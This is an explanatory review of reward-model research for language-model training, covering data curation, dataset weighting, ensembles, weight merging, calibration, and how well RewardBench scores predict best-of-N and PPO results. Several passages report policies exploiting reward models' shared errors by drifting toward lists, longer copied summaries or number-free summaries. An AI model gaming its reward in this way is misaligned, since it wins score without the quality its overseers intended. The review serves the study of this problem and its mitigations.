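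They compared curated and uncurated data on an early version of their dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not improve on the starting model, which was trained on a small, high-quality seed set. With curated data, the average score kept rising as they added more. In the final training run on this version, an eight-billion-parameter model overtook the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, after only 1.8% of the run, or about 290,000 pairs.

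Smaller experiments on one round of the first stage suggest that curation helps mainly because of human input. Having language models filter the added pairs without human examples improved the average score by only 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with giving them none.

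How people do the checking also matters. The seed model averaged 71.0 in this experiment. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had a description of what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 when they followed the full procedure with external tools. Each method used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on the three subsets before the checking differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the subsets could therefore explain the gain from 71.0 to 71.4, but the gain from 72.1 to 74.2 is much larger than 0.6 points.

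Liu and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the discarded pairs and added the pairs back, which raised the average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that most of the discarded labels were wrong by the standards of those benchmarks, though not necessarily by everyone's. The researchers say they didn't check the swapped pairs further.

Curation removes mistakes, but it also removes pairs whose source labels conflict with the annotators' instructions, so the curated data has more uniform preferences than the 40 sources. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences. The benefit they measured may therefore come partly from making the mixture less diverse.

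Whether more data helps may also depend on the kind of preference. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of larger-scale preference training cited by Liu and colleagues, found that performance improves with scale for objective preferences but not for subjective ones. This would make sense if labels agree with one another more often about correctness than about taste.

### MORE: changing the weight of each dataset

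Developers can change how much each dataset influences training instead of removing pairs. In an ordinary mixture, a dataset's weight in the loss is its share of the pairs. Datasets on which the model makes large errors also have more influence, because they produce larger gradients, which change the model's parameters more.

Zeng and colleagues propose a method called MORE, for multi-objective reward learning, which chooses new weights at every training step. With $K$ datasets, the loss is

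$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MORE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i \mathcal{L}_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i = 1$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs from dataset $i$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of that loss, the weights are the ones that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda} \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i\, g_i \Big\|^2$$

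To save computing time, the researchers calculate these gradients only for the output layer. They then use the weights to update the whole model.

Take two imaginary datasets with gradients $g_1 = (3, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. They disagree about the first parameter and agree about the second. The shortest combination has weights of 0.25 and 0.75:

$$0.25\,(3, 1) + 0.75\,(-1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The parts of the two gradients that disagree cancel, leaving the part they share. A small step against this combined gradient reduces the loss on both datasets. With equal weights, the combined gradient would be $(1, 1)$, which is at right angles to $g_2$, so a small step against it would reduce the loss on the first dataset but hardly change it on the second.

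The method can also weight datasets poorly when their gradients don't conflict. If the gradients were $(4, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, they would point in the same direction, yet the shortest combination would put all the weight on the second. The reward model would then learn more slowly from the first dataset, where it had more to learn.

Zeng and colleagues tested MORE on the five datasets from their earlier comparison, with about 40,000 training pairs from each. The table gives the average accuracy over the five test sets, recalculated from the individual results because some of the printed averages don't match them. The single-source column uses five separate reward models, each tested only on its own dataset:

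| Base model | Single-source | Plain mixture | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.5 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 65.4 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| LLaMa2-7B | 69.4 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 70.9 | 70.9 | 70.3 |

The smallest mixed-data model scores about three points lower than the five specialists, while the two largest score no lower. So a large enough reward model can learn five sets of preferences at once. MORE makes little difference to accuracy, scoring from 0.7 points above the plain mixture to 0.6 points below it. The standard error of each average is about 0.6.

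The clearer effect is on calibration, which is how well a reward model's predicted probabilities match its accuracy. Zeng and colleagues sort predictions into ten groups by probability and measure the gap between average probability and accuracy in each. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to its choices on 100 pairs and gets 80 of them right, the gap for that group is 0.1. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. MORE lowered it from 0.054 to 0.036 for the smallest model and from 0.057 to 0.046 for LLaMa2-7B. The reduction was smaller for LLaMa2-13B, from 0.056 to 0.050.

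The MORE paper attributes the improvement to less extreme rewards. A useful comparison would be to divide all of the plain mixture's rewards by a constant, which would also make them less extreme without changing any rankings or requiring retraining.

Zeng and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of four responses to each prompt, then trained the language model Alpaca on the chosen responses. GPT-4 preferred the version trained on MORE's choices in 44% to 45% of comparisons and the one trained on the plain mixture's choices in 32% to 34%, with the rest tied. The two kinds of reward model had nearly the same accuracy on the relevant data, so accuracy alone would not have predicted this difference.

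None of these accuracies measures generalisation to a new dataset, because all five test sets come from sources in the mixture. A large model could do well on all five by recognising which dataset a prompt probably came from and applying that dataset's preferences. For example, it might favour refusals on prompts that look like Harmless and full answers on prompts that look like Helpful. That would not help it with a new dataset whose prompts resemble one source but whose labels follow the preferences of another.

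### An experiment that would isolate generalisation

To measure generalisation directly, researchers could leave out one dataset at a time, train on a mixture of the others and test on the omitted one. Each mixture should contain as many pairs in total as the training set of each single-source model. With Zeng and colleagues' five datasets, each single-source model could train on 16,000 pairs and each mixture could contain 4,000 pairs from each of four datasets. Even WebGPT, the smallest, has enough pairs for this without repeating any.

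Let $b_j$ be the accuracy on dataset $j$ of the mixture that leaves it out, and $a_{ij}$ the accuracy on $j$ of the model trained only on dataset $i$. The gain from mixing is

$$G_j = b_j - \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij}$$

Averaging the single-source scores lets researchers compare the mixture with a typical single-source model, but developers would also want a comparison with the best one. On the Arena test, for example, Lin and colleagues' UltraFeedback and HH models averaged 70.9%, but the UltraFeedback model alone scored 74.4%. A mixture of the two datasets that scored 72% would have a positive gain over that average, but training on UltraFeedback alone would still be better. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to choose the best single source without looking at results on the left-out dataset.

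Two further mixtures would separate the effects of variety, quantity and familiarity. With invented accuracies, the results for one left-out dataset might be:

| Training data | Accuracy on the left-out dataset |
|---|---|
| 16,000 pairs from one other dataset | 62 |
| 4,000 pairs from each of four other datasets | 64 |
| 16,000 pairs from each of four other datasets | 65 |
| The same, plus 16,000 pairs from the dataset itself | 71 |

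Variety would then add 2 points, additional data from the same sources 1 point, and in-distribution training 6 points (including the effect of the extra pairs). Someone comparing only the top and bottom rows would attribute all 9 points to mixing.

All the models should start from the same base model, because the base model can matter as much as the data. Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but average 79.3 and 85.8 over the seven benchmarks. Datasets that share prompts or annotators should be left out together. If only Harmless is left out, for example, a model trained on Helpful still learns from part of the same Anthropic project. Any model used to filter the training data must not have been trained on labels from the left-out dataset.

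Each combination needs several training runs with different seeds. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of $0.8 \times \sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.5$ points, compared with 1.1 for single runs. Five single-source models and five leave-one-out mixtures, with five seeds each, require 50 training runs, which is feasible with a base model as small as Pythia-1.4B. More seeds don't reduce the sampling error from the test pairs, so the researchers would also need large test sets and paired comparisons.

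The gain $G_j$ should be reported separately for each dataset. Harmless seems to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' other four datasets, so a model trained on those four would probably do badly on it, however varied the mixture was. A model trained on a mixture without WebGPT, however, might do well on WebGPT. An average gain near zero could then mean that mixing helps with unfamiliar text but fails when preferences conflict, and developers would need to know which case their own data resembles.

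## Does combining several reward models generalise better than one?

Training on a mixture of datasets still produces a single reward model, and nothing checks that model's mistakes. Developers can instead train several reward models and either combine their scores, which makes an ensemble, or average their parameters to get one merged model.

### Ways of combining reward models

Suppose that $K$ reward models give a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$. The simplest ensemble takes the mean:

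$$R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y)$$

One model that badly overrates a response can pull the mean up. Taking the lowest reward is more cautious, because a response then scores high only if every model rates it highly:

$$R_{\min}(x,y) = \min_k r_k(x,y)$$

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both rules and a third, which subtracts a penalty when the models disagree:

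$$R_{\text{pen}}(x,y) = R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - R_{\text{mean}}(x,y)\big)^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A majority vote ignores the size of the rewards and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[r_k(x,y_1) > r_k(x,y_2)\big] > \frac{K}{2}$$

Weight averaging combines the parameters instead of the scores. If $\phi_k$ stands for all the parameters of model $k$, the merged model has the parameters

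$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_k$$

A neural network isn't a linear function of its parameters, so the merged model's reward generally differs from the mean of the $K$ rewards.

Here is how the four scoring rules might treat two responses, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | A |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | B |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | B |
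| Mean | 1.50 | 1.10 | A |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 1.00 | B |
| Mean minus penalty | 0.93 | 1.10 | B |
| Majority vote | 1 vote | 2 votes | B |

The mean is the only rule that ranks the pair wrongly if Model 1 has overrated a bad response, but it is also the only rule that ranks the pair correctly if Model 1 alone detects that A is correct.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

Bradley-Terry training only determines the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so each model's rewards can include a different arbitrary constant. Suppose Model 1 scored everything ten points lower, giving −7.0 to A and −8.8 to B. It would still score A higher, and the mean would still put A ahead by 0.4. But Model 1's scores would now be the lowest for both responses, so the minimum rule would use only those scores and switch from B to A. The penalty rule would also switch to A.

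Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the two rewards in each pair centred on zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number, such as 0.01. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would get a large penalty, while rewards of 0.4 and −0.4, which differ by the same amount, would get none.

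Averaging doesn't help if one model's rewards are much more spread out than the others', because that model dominates the mean. Developers can standardise each model's rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, but the result depends on which responses they include. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on combining different kinds of reward in reinforcement learning, describes groups of four responses whose length scores all lay between 0.61 and 0.76. Standardising within such a group gives these small differences the same spread as important ones, and the paper suggests that training may then waste effort on noise. Standardising over a whole batch of prompts keeps the differences small. Voting avoids the problem, but it ignores the size of every difference.

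### When do several models beat one?

Suppose that three reward models each pick the better response in 70% of pairs and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Three identical models would stay at 70%. If each model were right only 40% of the time, voting would lower the accuracy to 35.2%.

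Both effects can occur on the same test. For example, three models might each have an accuracy of 85% on four fifths of the pairs but only 10% on the remaining fifth, where they all wrongly favour long answers. Each model's overall accuracy is then 70%. If their mistakes are independent within each group, a majority vote is right on 94% of the first group and 3% of the second, or 75.7% overall. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above 80%.

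The mean of the rewards has a similar limit. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the error in the mean is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{K}$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and five models, the variance is $0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6$. Ten models would reduce it to 0.55, and no number of models could bring it below 0.5. Five models with a correlation of 0.3 would have a variance of 0.44, so making the models less correlated can reduce the variance more than adding models.

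Training each model on a different dataset might reduce the correlation, but it would also give the ensemble conflicting preferences. If Zeng and colleagues' five single-source models voted, the Harmless model could lose to the other four on its own test pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by giving every model for a task the same training data and varying only the random seeds.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

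Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, from 220 million to three billion parameters. Versions of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, the researchers then trained five reward models from each version, again with different seeds, which made 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers (with Anthropic's Helpful data), and writing factually consistent news summaries.

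The 25 models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data from the training source. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The models disagreed much more about new responses from a policy. In one test, the researchers had pairs of reward models choose the best of several summaries. These are the shares of prompts on which two of the largest models chose the same one:

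| Summaries to choose from | Chance | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 26.2% | 43.3% |

Given 16 summaries to choose from, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different ones 60% of the time. Training the policy by reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree even more, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak.

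The first row shows roughly how correlated the models' mistakes are. Two models with 71.4% accuracy and independent mistakes would agree on $0.714^2 + 0.286^2 \approx 59\%$ of pairs. Agreement of 78.1% implies a correlation of about 0.46 between their mistakes, and 85.9% implies about 0.65. These estimates assume the models are as accurate on the policy's summaries as on the held-out pairs, which the researchers couldn't check because the new summaries had no human labels.

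A reward model also overrates the responses it selects. When one of the largest models chose from 64 summaries, it scored its choice an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The gap was only 1.68 points, about a quarter smaller, when scored by models with a different pretraining seed. It was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, because they shared more of the first model's errors.

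These results show that average accuracy can miss differences between reward models. A leaderboard based on held-out accuracy would put all 25 models within a point or two of one another, yet a developer would get different answers depending on which one they used. An average over several datasets might separate the models better if some of the datasets contained responses like the policy's, but Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test the models on a multi-dataset benchmark.

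### Ensembles reduce errors but keep the shared ones

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of some had different pretraining seeds, while the members of others shared a pretraining seed and differed only in the later training. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, compared each selected response with an ordinary one from the same policy. The table shows how often it preferred the selected response when the ensembles used the mean:

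| Reward model used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five of that size, same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five of that size, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five of 770 million, different pretraining seeds | 85.0% | 79.2% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model of the same size as their members, and varying the pretraining seed helped more. But the smaller models in the last row, with 3.85 billion parameters in total, did about as well as one model with three billion, so an ensemble is less clearly better than a larger model that takes similar compute to run. Pretraining five language models for an ensemble is also too expensive for most developers.

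The scoring rule mattered less than which models were combined. For the largest models with different pretraining seeds, the result on summaries ranged from 88.3% with the minimum score to 90.0% with the mean. At the smallest size, the minimum and a rule that subtracts the standard deviation did slightly better than the mean.

T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate, so it may share some of their mistakes. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on this data. Its ratings also favoured ensembles over single models, but showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the policy worse.

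Reinforcement learning optimises harder against a reward model than best-of-N sampling does, because training can shift the policy towards outputs that the model scores too highly. With the smallest models on the summarisation task, lowering the drift penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the average T5-XXL reward from −0.46 to −1.78 for policies trained with a single reward model. The reward fell from −0.34 to −0.82 for policies trained with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. The ensemble prevented most of the drop, but the policy still got worse while its score from the ensemble rose.

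The remaining problems came from features that every reward model in the ensemble favoured. On the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. On the news task, where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, leaving fewer details that could be wrong.

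A penalty for disagreement can't prevent this, because the models give similar scores. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. During training, a policy can reach responses far from that data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

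### More favourable results with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with seven billion parameters, which they treated as the true standard. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, with between seven million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members that shared a pretrained model and differed only in the random seeds used after pretraining. In some experiments, they reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

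The experiments used best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final score, as measured by the true standard, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the minimum score or penalising disagreement showed no sign of selecting worse responses as N grew, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy.

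These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Coste and colleagues also report how often the ensemble's choice scored higher than a single model's under the true standard. With the disagreement penalty, the ensemble won 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones, so the improvements of 30% and 75% correspond to almost the same win rate. The win rate was higher for the models with 1.3 billion parameters, at 73.8% with noisy labels.

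In reinforcement learning, ensembles alone reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small drift penalty of 0.01 to either the minimum or the disagreement penalty eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single model needed a drift penalty of 0.2, which also limited useful improvement. Ensembles of four did nearly as well as ensembles of five.

The simulated standard probably explains part of the difference from Eisenstein and colleagues' results. If that standard overrates lists, a policy that produces only lists counts as a success. Random label errors also favour an ensemble, because they contain no consistent pattern for all its members to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, in which annotators can share a bias, and trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gives it more opportunity to find mistakes that the members share.

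Both studies found that tests on held-out data don't identify the safest reward model. In Coste and colleagues' study, one reward model had the highest validation loss in its group but never led best-of-N sampling to choose worse responses as N grew, whereas some with lower losses did.

### Weight averaging

Running an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. A merged model takes no more compute than a single one, but merging only works if the models share an architecture and start from the same pretrained model. Otherwise two networks may store the same knowledge in different places, and averaging their parameters would destroy it. Merging therefore can't combine models with different pretraining seeds, the kind of variation that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

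In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) merged reward models trained on the same preference data in different orders and with different training settings. They started some runs from different checkpoints of the earlier instruction training, to make the models more varied while keeping their common origin. Merging two such models produced one at least as accurate as the two were on average.

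The theoretical argument for merging is that it favours features that every run learns. In a simplified two-layer network, let $p_j$ be the probability that a training run learns to use feature $j$. With a very large number of runs, an ensemble, which averages the runs' scores, gives the feature a weight proportional to $p_j$. Merging separately averages the layer that detects the feature and the layer that uses it. Each layer contributes a factor of $p_j$, so the weight is proportional to $p_j^2$. A feature that 90% of runs learn and one that 20% learn would have relative weights of 0.9 and 0.2 in an ensemble, but 0.81 and 0.04 in a merged model.

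Merging should help against mislabelled pairs if each run memorises them differently. It doesn't reduce a preference that every run learns, such as one for long answers, because $p_j = 1$ gives that preference a weight of 1 in both the merged model and the ensemble. The merged model can therefore keep the ensemble's shared mistakes. It could also lose a useful feature that only a few runs learn.

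Ramé and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, using preference labels from a large language model. On 92,000 pairs of summaries from new policies, accuracy stayed between about 75.8% and 76.5% for single models, ensembles of two models and merged pairs of models. When they reversed 25% of the training labels, merged models matched fewer of the reversed labels than ensembles did and were more accurate on the new summaries by less than a percentage point.

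The difference was much larger after reinforcement learning. A policy trained with the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, although the two reward models would have almost the same accuracy on a leaderboard. The language model that had labelled the training data also judged these comparisons. The result therefore shows that merging transmits the labelling model's preferences better, but people might not prefer the policy's summaries as often.

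Merging ten models instead of six delayed when the policy started to get worse, but did not improve its best result. The researchers suspect that the four additional models were less accurate. To save computing time, they compared merging only with ensembles of two models, so they did not measure whether merging six models works better than a score ensemble of six.

### Merging a reward model with a maths model

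Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged a reward model with an ordinary language model that had learned mathematics. This adds knowledge of a subject without any preference data for it. They kept the reward model's output layer and combined the other shared parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{maths}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the maths model, which they set to 0.35. All the models had seven billion parameters and descended from Llama 2. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are existing maths models, and the researchers trained the code model themselves. The accuracies on RewardBench were:

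| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Merged with the code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 |

Merging the reward model with a maths model raised accuracy on maths by 11 or 17 points and also helped with code. Accuracy fell by about three points on Chat Hard and one on Safety, where the original model was already below chance. The usual average of the four categories rose only from 65.4 to 67.3 after the merge with MAmmoTH, so it obscures most of the gain in maths and the losses elsewhere.

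Part of the gain could come from the boxed answers in RewardBench's correct solutions. Best-of-16 sampling is a useful check. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reward model chose a correct answer 35.3% of the time by itself, 40.7% after merging with MetaMath and 40.5% with MAmmoTH. Both merges helped, but MAmmoTH's 5.6-point lead over MetaMath on RewardBench maths disappeared. The gap was wider for a reward model built on Mistral, where merging raised RewardBench maths accuracy from 55% to 85% but the GSM8K result only from 44.2% to 46.6%. Merging with the code model did not improve best-of-16 results on a programming test, which the researchers attribute to the small number of correct programs to choose from.

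These reward models are weak by current standards. The best newer models already score close to the maximum on RewardBench, so merging could hardly add 17 points to their maths scores. The T5 and Pythia models in the 2023 studies were smaller still. These results help explain why combining models can help, but they are not useful for predicting how much it would improve a strong reward model from 2025 or 2026.

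### The training loss can decide whether merging helps

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* that merging can also lower a benchmark score. Their reward models predict ratings for several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and combine them into one reward. They trained one version that predicts each rating directly and two that represent uncertainty by predicting a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each rating.

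One of these two learns by maximum likelihood. For a true rating $R$, the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}} = \log s + \frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2}$$

The other draws a random rating from its predicted distribution and learns to reduce the squared error. With $\alpha$ as a random number from a standard normal distribution, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = (\mu + \alpha s - R)^2$$

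For each version, Lou and colleagues merged two models with different seeds and compared RewardBench scores. Merging raised the direct version's score slightly and the squared-error version's considerably, but lowered the maximum-likelihood version's. They suggest that the random draws had already made the squared-error version robust to noise, including the noise that merging adds to the parameters. They did not test this explanation separately, and they merged only one pair of models for each loss, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

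The result also complicates the paper's comparison between the squared-error version, which scores 89.9 on RewardBench, and the direct version, which scores 88.3. The researchers take the difference as evidence for modelling uncertainty, but some of it may come from merging, because their standard squared-error model is itself a merger of two models.

### Keeping the disagreement

An ensemble can also reveal when not to trust a reward. Lou and colleagues measured the largest gap between the rewards of three models:

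$$u(x,y) = \max_{i,j}\big(r_i(x,y) - r_j(x,y)\big)$$

The gap between the models' scores was larger for unfamiliar inputs, such as multiplications of large random numbers, than for examples from the training data. On held-out preference pairs, accuracy was higher when the researchers left out the responses with the largest gaps. A developer could have a person review those cases, but this too can only catch mistakes that the models don't share.

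Disagreement between people calls for different treatment, because averaging it away hides the minority's preferences. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, want the reward models in an ensemble to disagree as often as people do. If $p^*$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and reward model $k$ has weight $\alpha_k$, with the weights adding up to one, the ensemble's share is

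$$\hat p = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\mathbb{1}\big[r_k(x,y_1) > r_k(x,y_2)\big]$$

The calibration error is the average of $(\hat p - p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs of responses. Suppose 70% of people prefer $y_1$. A single deterministic reward must rank one response first, so its $\hat p$ is 0 or 1, and the smallest possible error is $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$. If two of three equally weighted reward models rank $y_1$ first, $\hat p$ is $2/3$ and the error is $(0.667-0.7)^2 \approx 0.001$.

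Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. This is because, if $K$ people drawn at random each contribute a reward function that reflects their own preferences, the expected squared error on a pair is $p^*(1-p^*)/K$, which is at most $1/(4K)$. Some group of 25 people must therefore have an average error of 0.01 or less, however large the population.

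In practice, nobody can observe these reward functions directly, and the researchers prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general. They instead add reward models one at a time, training each on the error left by the previous ones. They report that the resulting ensembles have a lower calibration error than the best possible single deterministic reward, and that the models in each ensemble vary in their preferences.

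The word "deterministic" matters in this comparison because a single Bradley-Terry model can also express a 70% preference through the size of the reward difference. But a policy that maximises that model's reward will still favour the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate policy for each reward model, then either showing users several answers, letting them choose a policy, or picking a policy at random according to the weights. This avoids averaging the rewards into a single score that has to satisfy groups with conflicting preferences.

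## Does a higher average score mean a better trained language model?

Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different policies, as happened with WARM's merged model. Training a policy with a reward model and testing that policy measures the reward model's usefulness directly, but this is slow. Each training run took Malik and colleagues two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU hours, while running an eight-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes.

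*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls the direct method noisy, because the result depends on the training algorithm, the policy and the settings as well as on the reward model. A benchmark score would save much of this work if it predicted the outcome. How well it predicts the outcome depends on whether the reward model is used to select finished answers or to train a policy.

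### Best-of-N sampling

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had not yet had preference training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH (maths), HumanEval+ (code), IFEval (following instructions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (factual questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat). They then measured how well each reward model's chosen answers did on the tests.

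The average result on the seven tests has a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, so the score accounts for about three quarters of the variance in that average between reward models. The factuality domain predicts the average best, and the maths domain is an especially good guide to results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+. The focus and ties domains predict less, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of a test that measures those skills directly. IFEval and PopQA are the hardest tests to predict, but they also correlate less with the other tests.

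The correlation would probably be lower for a developer choosing only among good reward models. Malik and colleagues publish individual best-of-16 results for 17 of their own models, three of which are the poor controls mentioned earlier. The correlation between these results and RewardBench 2 scores is 0.92 across all 17 models, but 0.66 without the controls.

How much the reward model matters depends on the language model too. The researchers also tried stronger language models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that choosing between the answers made little difference. A developer who uses a strong language model would need harder prompts to see a difference between reward models.

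*PRMB*, the benchmark of counselling conversations, reports a rank correlation of 0.70 between its scores and best-of-N results in counselling, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The published significance levels imply that the comparison included only nine reward models. With so few, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking can change the correlation by 0.07, so the difference is no evidence that either benchmark predicts best-of-N results better. The comparison also favours PRMB because it measures success by how closely the selected reply resembles the original counsellor's reply, which PRMB also uses as the chosen response.

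### Training with PPO

Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes answers with higher-than-expected rewards more likely while limiting how much each update changes the model. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT separately with each of the 17 reward models and averaged each trained model's scores over nine tests. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the Tulu preference data averaged 60.3.

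| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Poor controls | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

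(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

In the first row, RewardBench 2 scores differ by 19 points, but the trained policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest of the nine. A very bad reward model does harm the policy, since the one that scored 6.1 lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Above a score of about 50, a better reward model made no visible difference to the policy. Part of the reason may be that Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline.

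The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models descend from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the poor PPO results. The reward models trained only on Skywork data had the right base model, but their training prompts differed from the ones in PPO. They also did worse than the nine in the first row, but by a smaller margin.

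The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the result after PPO is 0.72 over all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three controls. The positive correlation comes from a few very poor reward models and the negative one from the mismatched models at the top, so neither shows how PPO results generally depend on the score. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly.

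The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use its checkpoint. Developers would apply the same training data and settings to a reward model that starts from their own policy or a closely related model, with prompts like those they plan to use in reinforcement learning. Training an eight-billion-parameter reward model took the researchers 64 GPU hours per pass through the data, about a twelfth of what one PPO run required.

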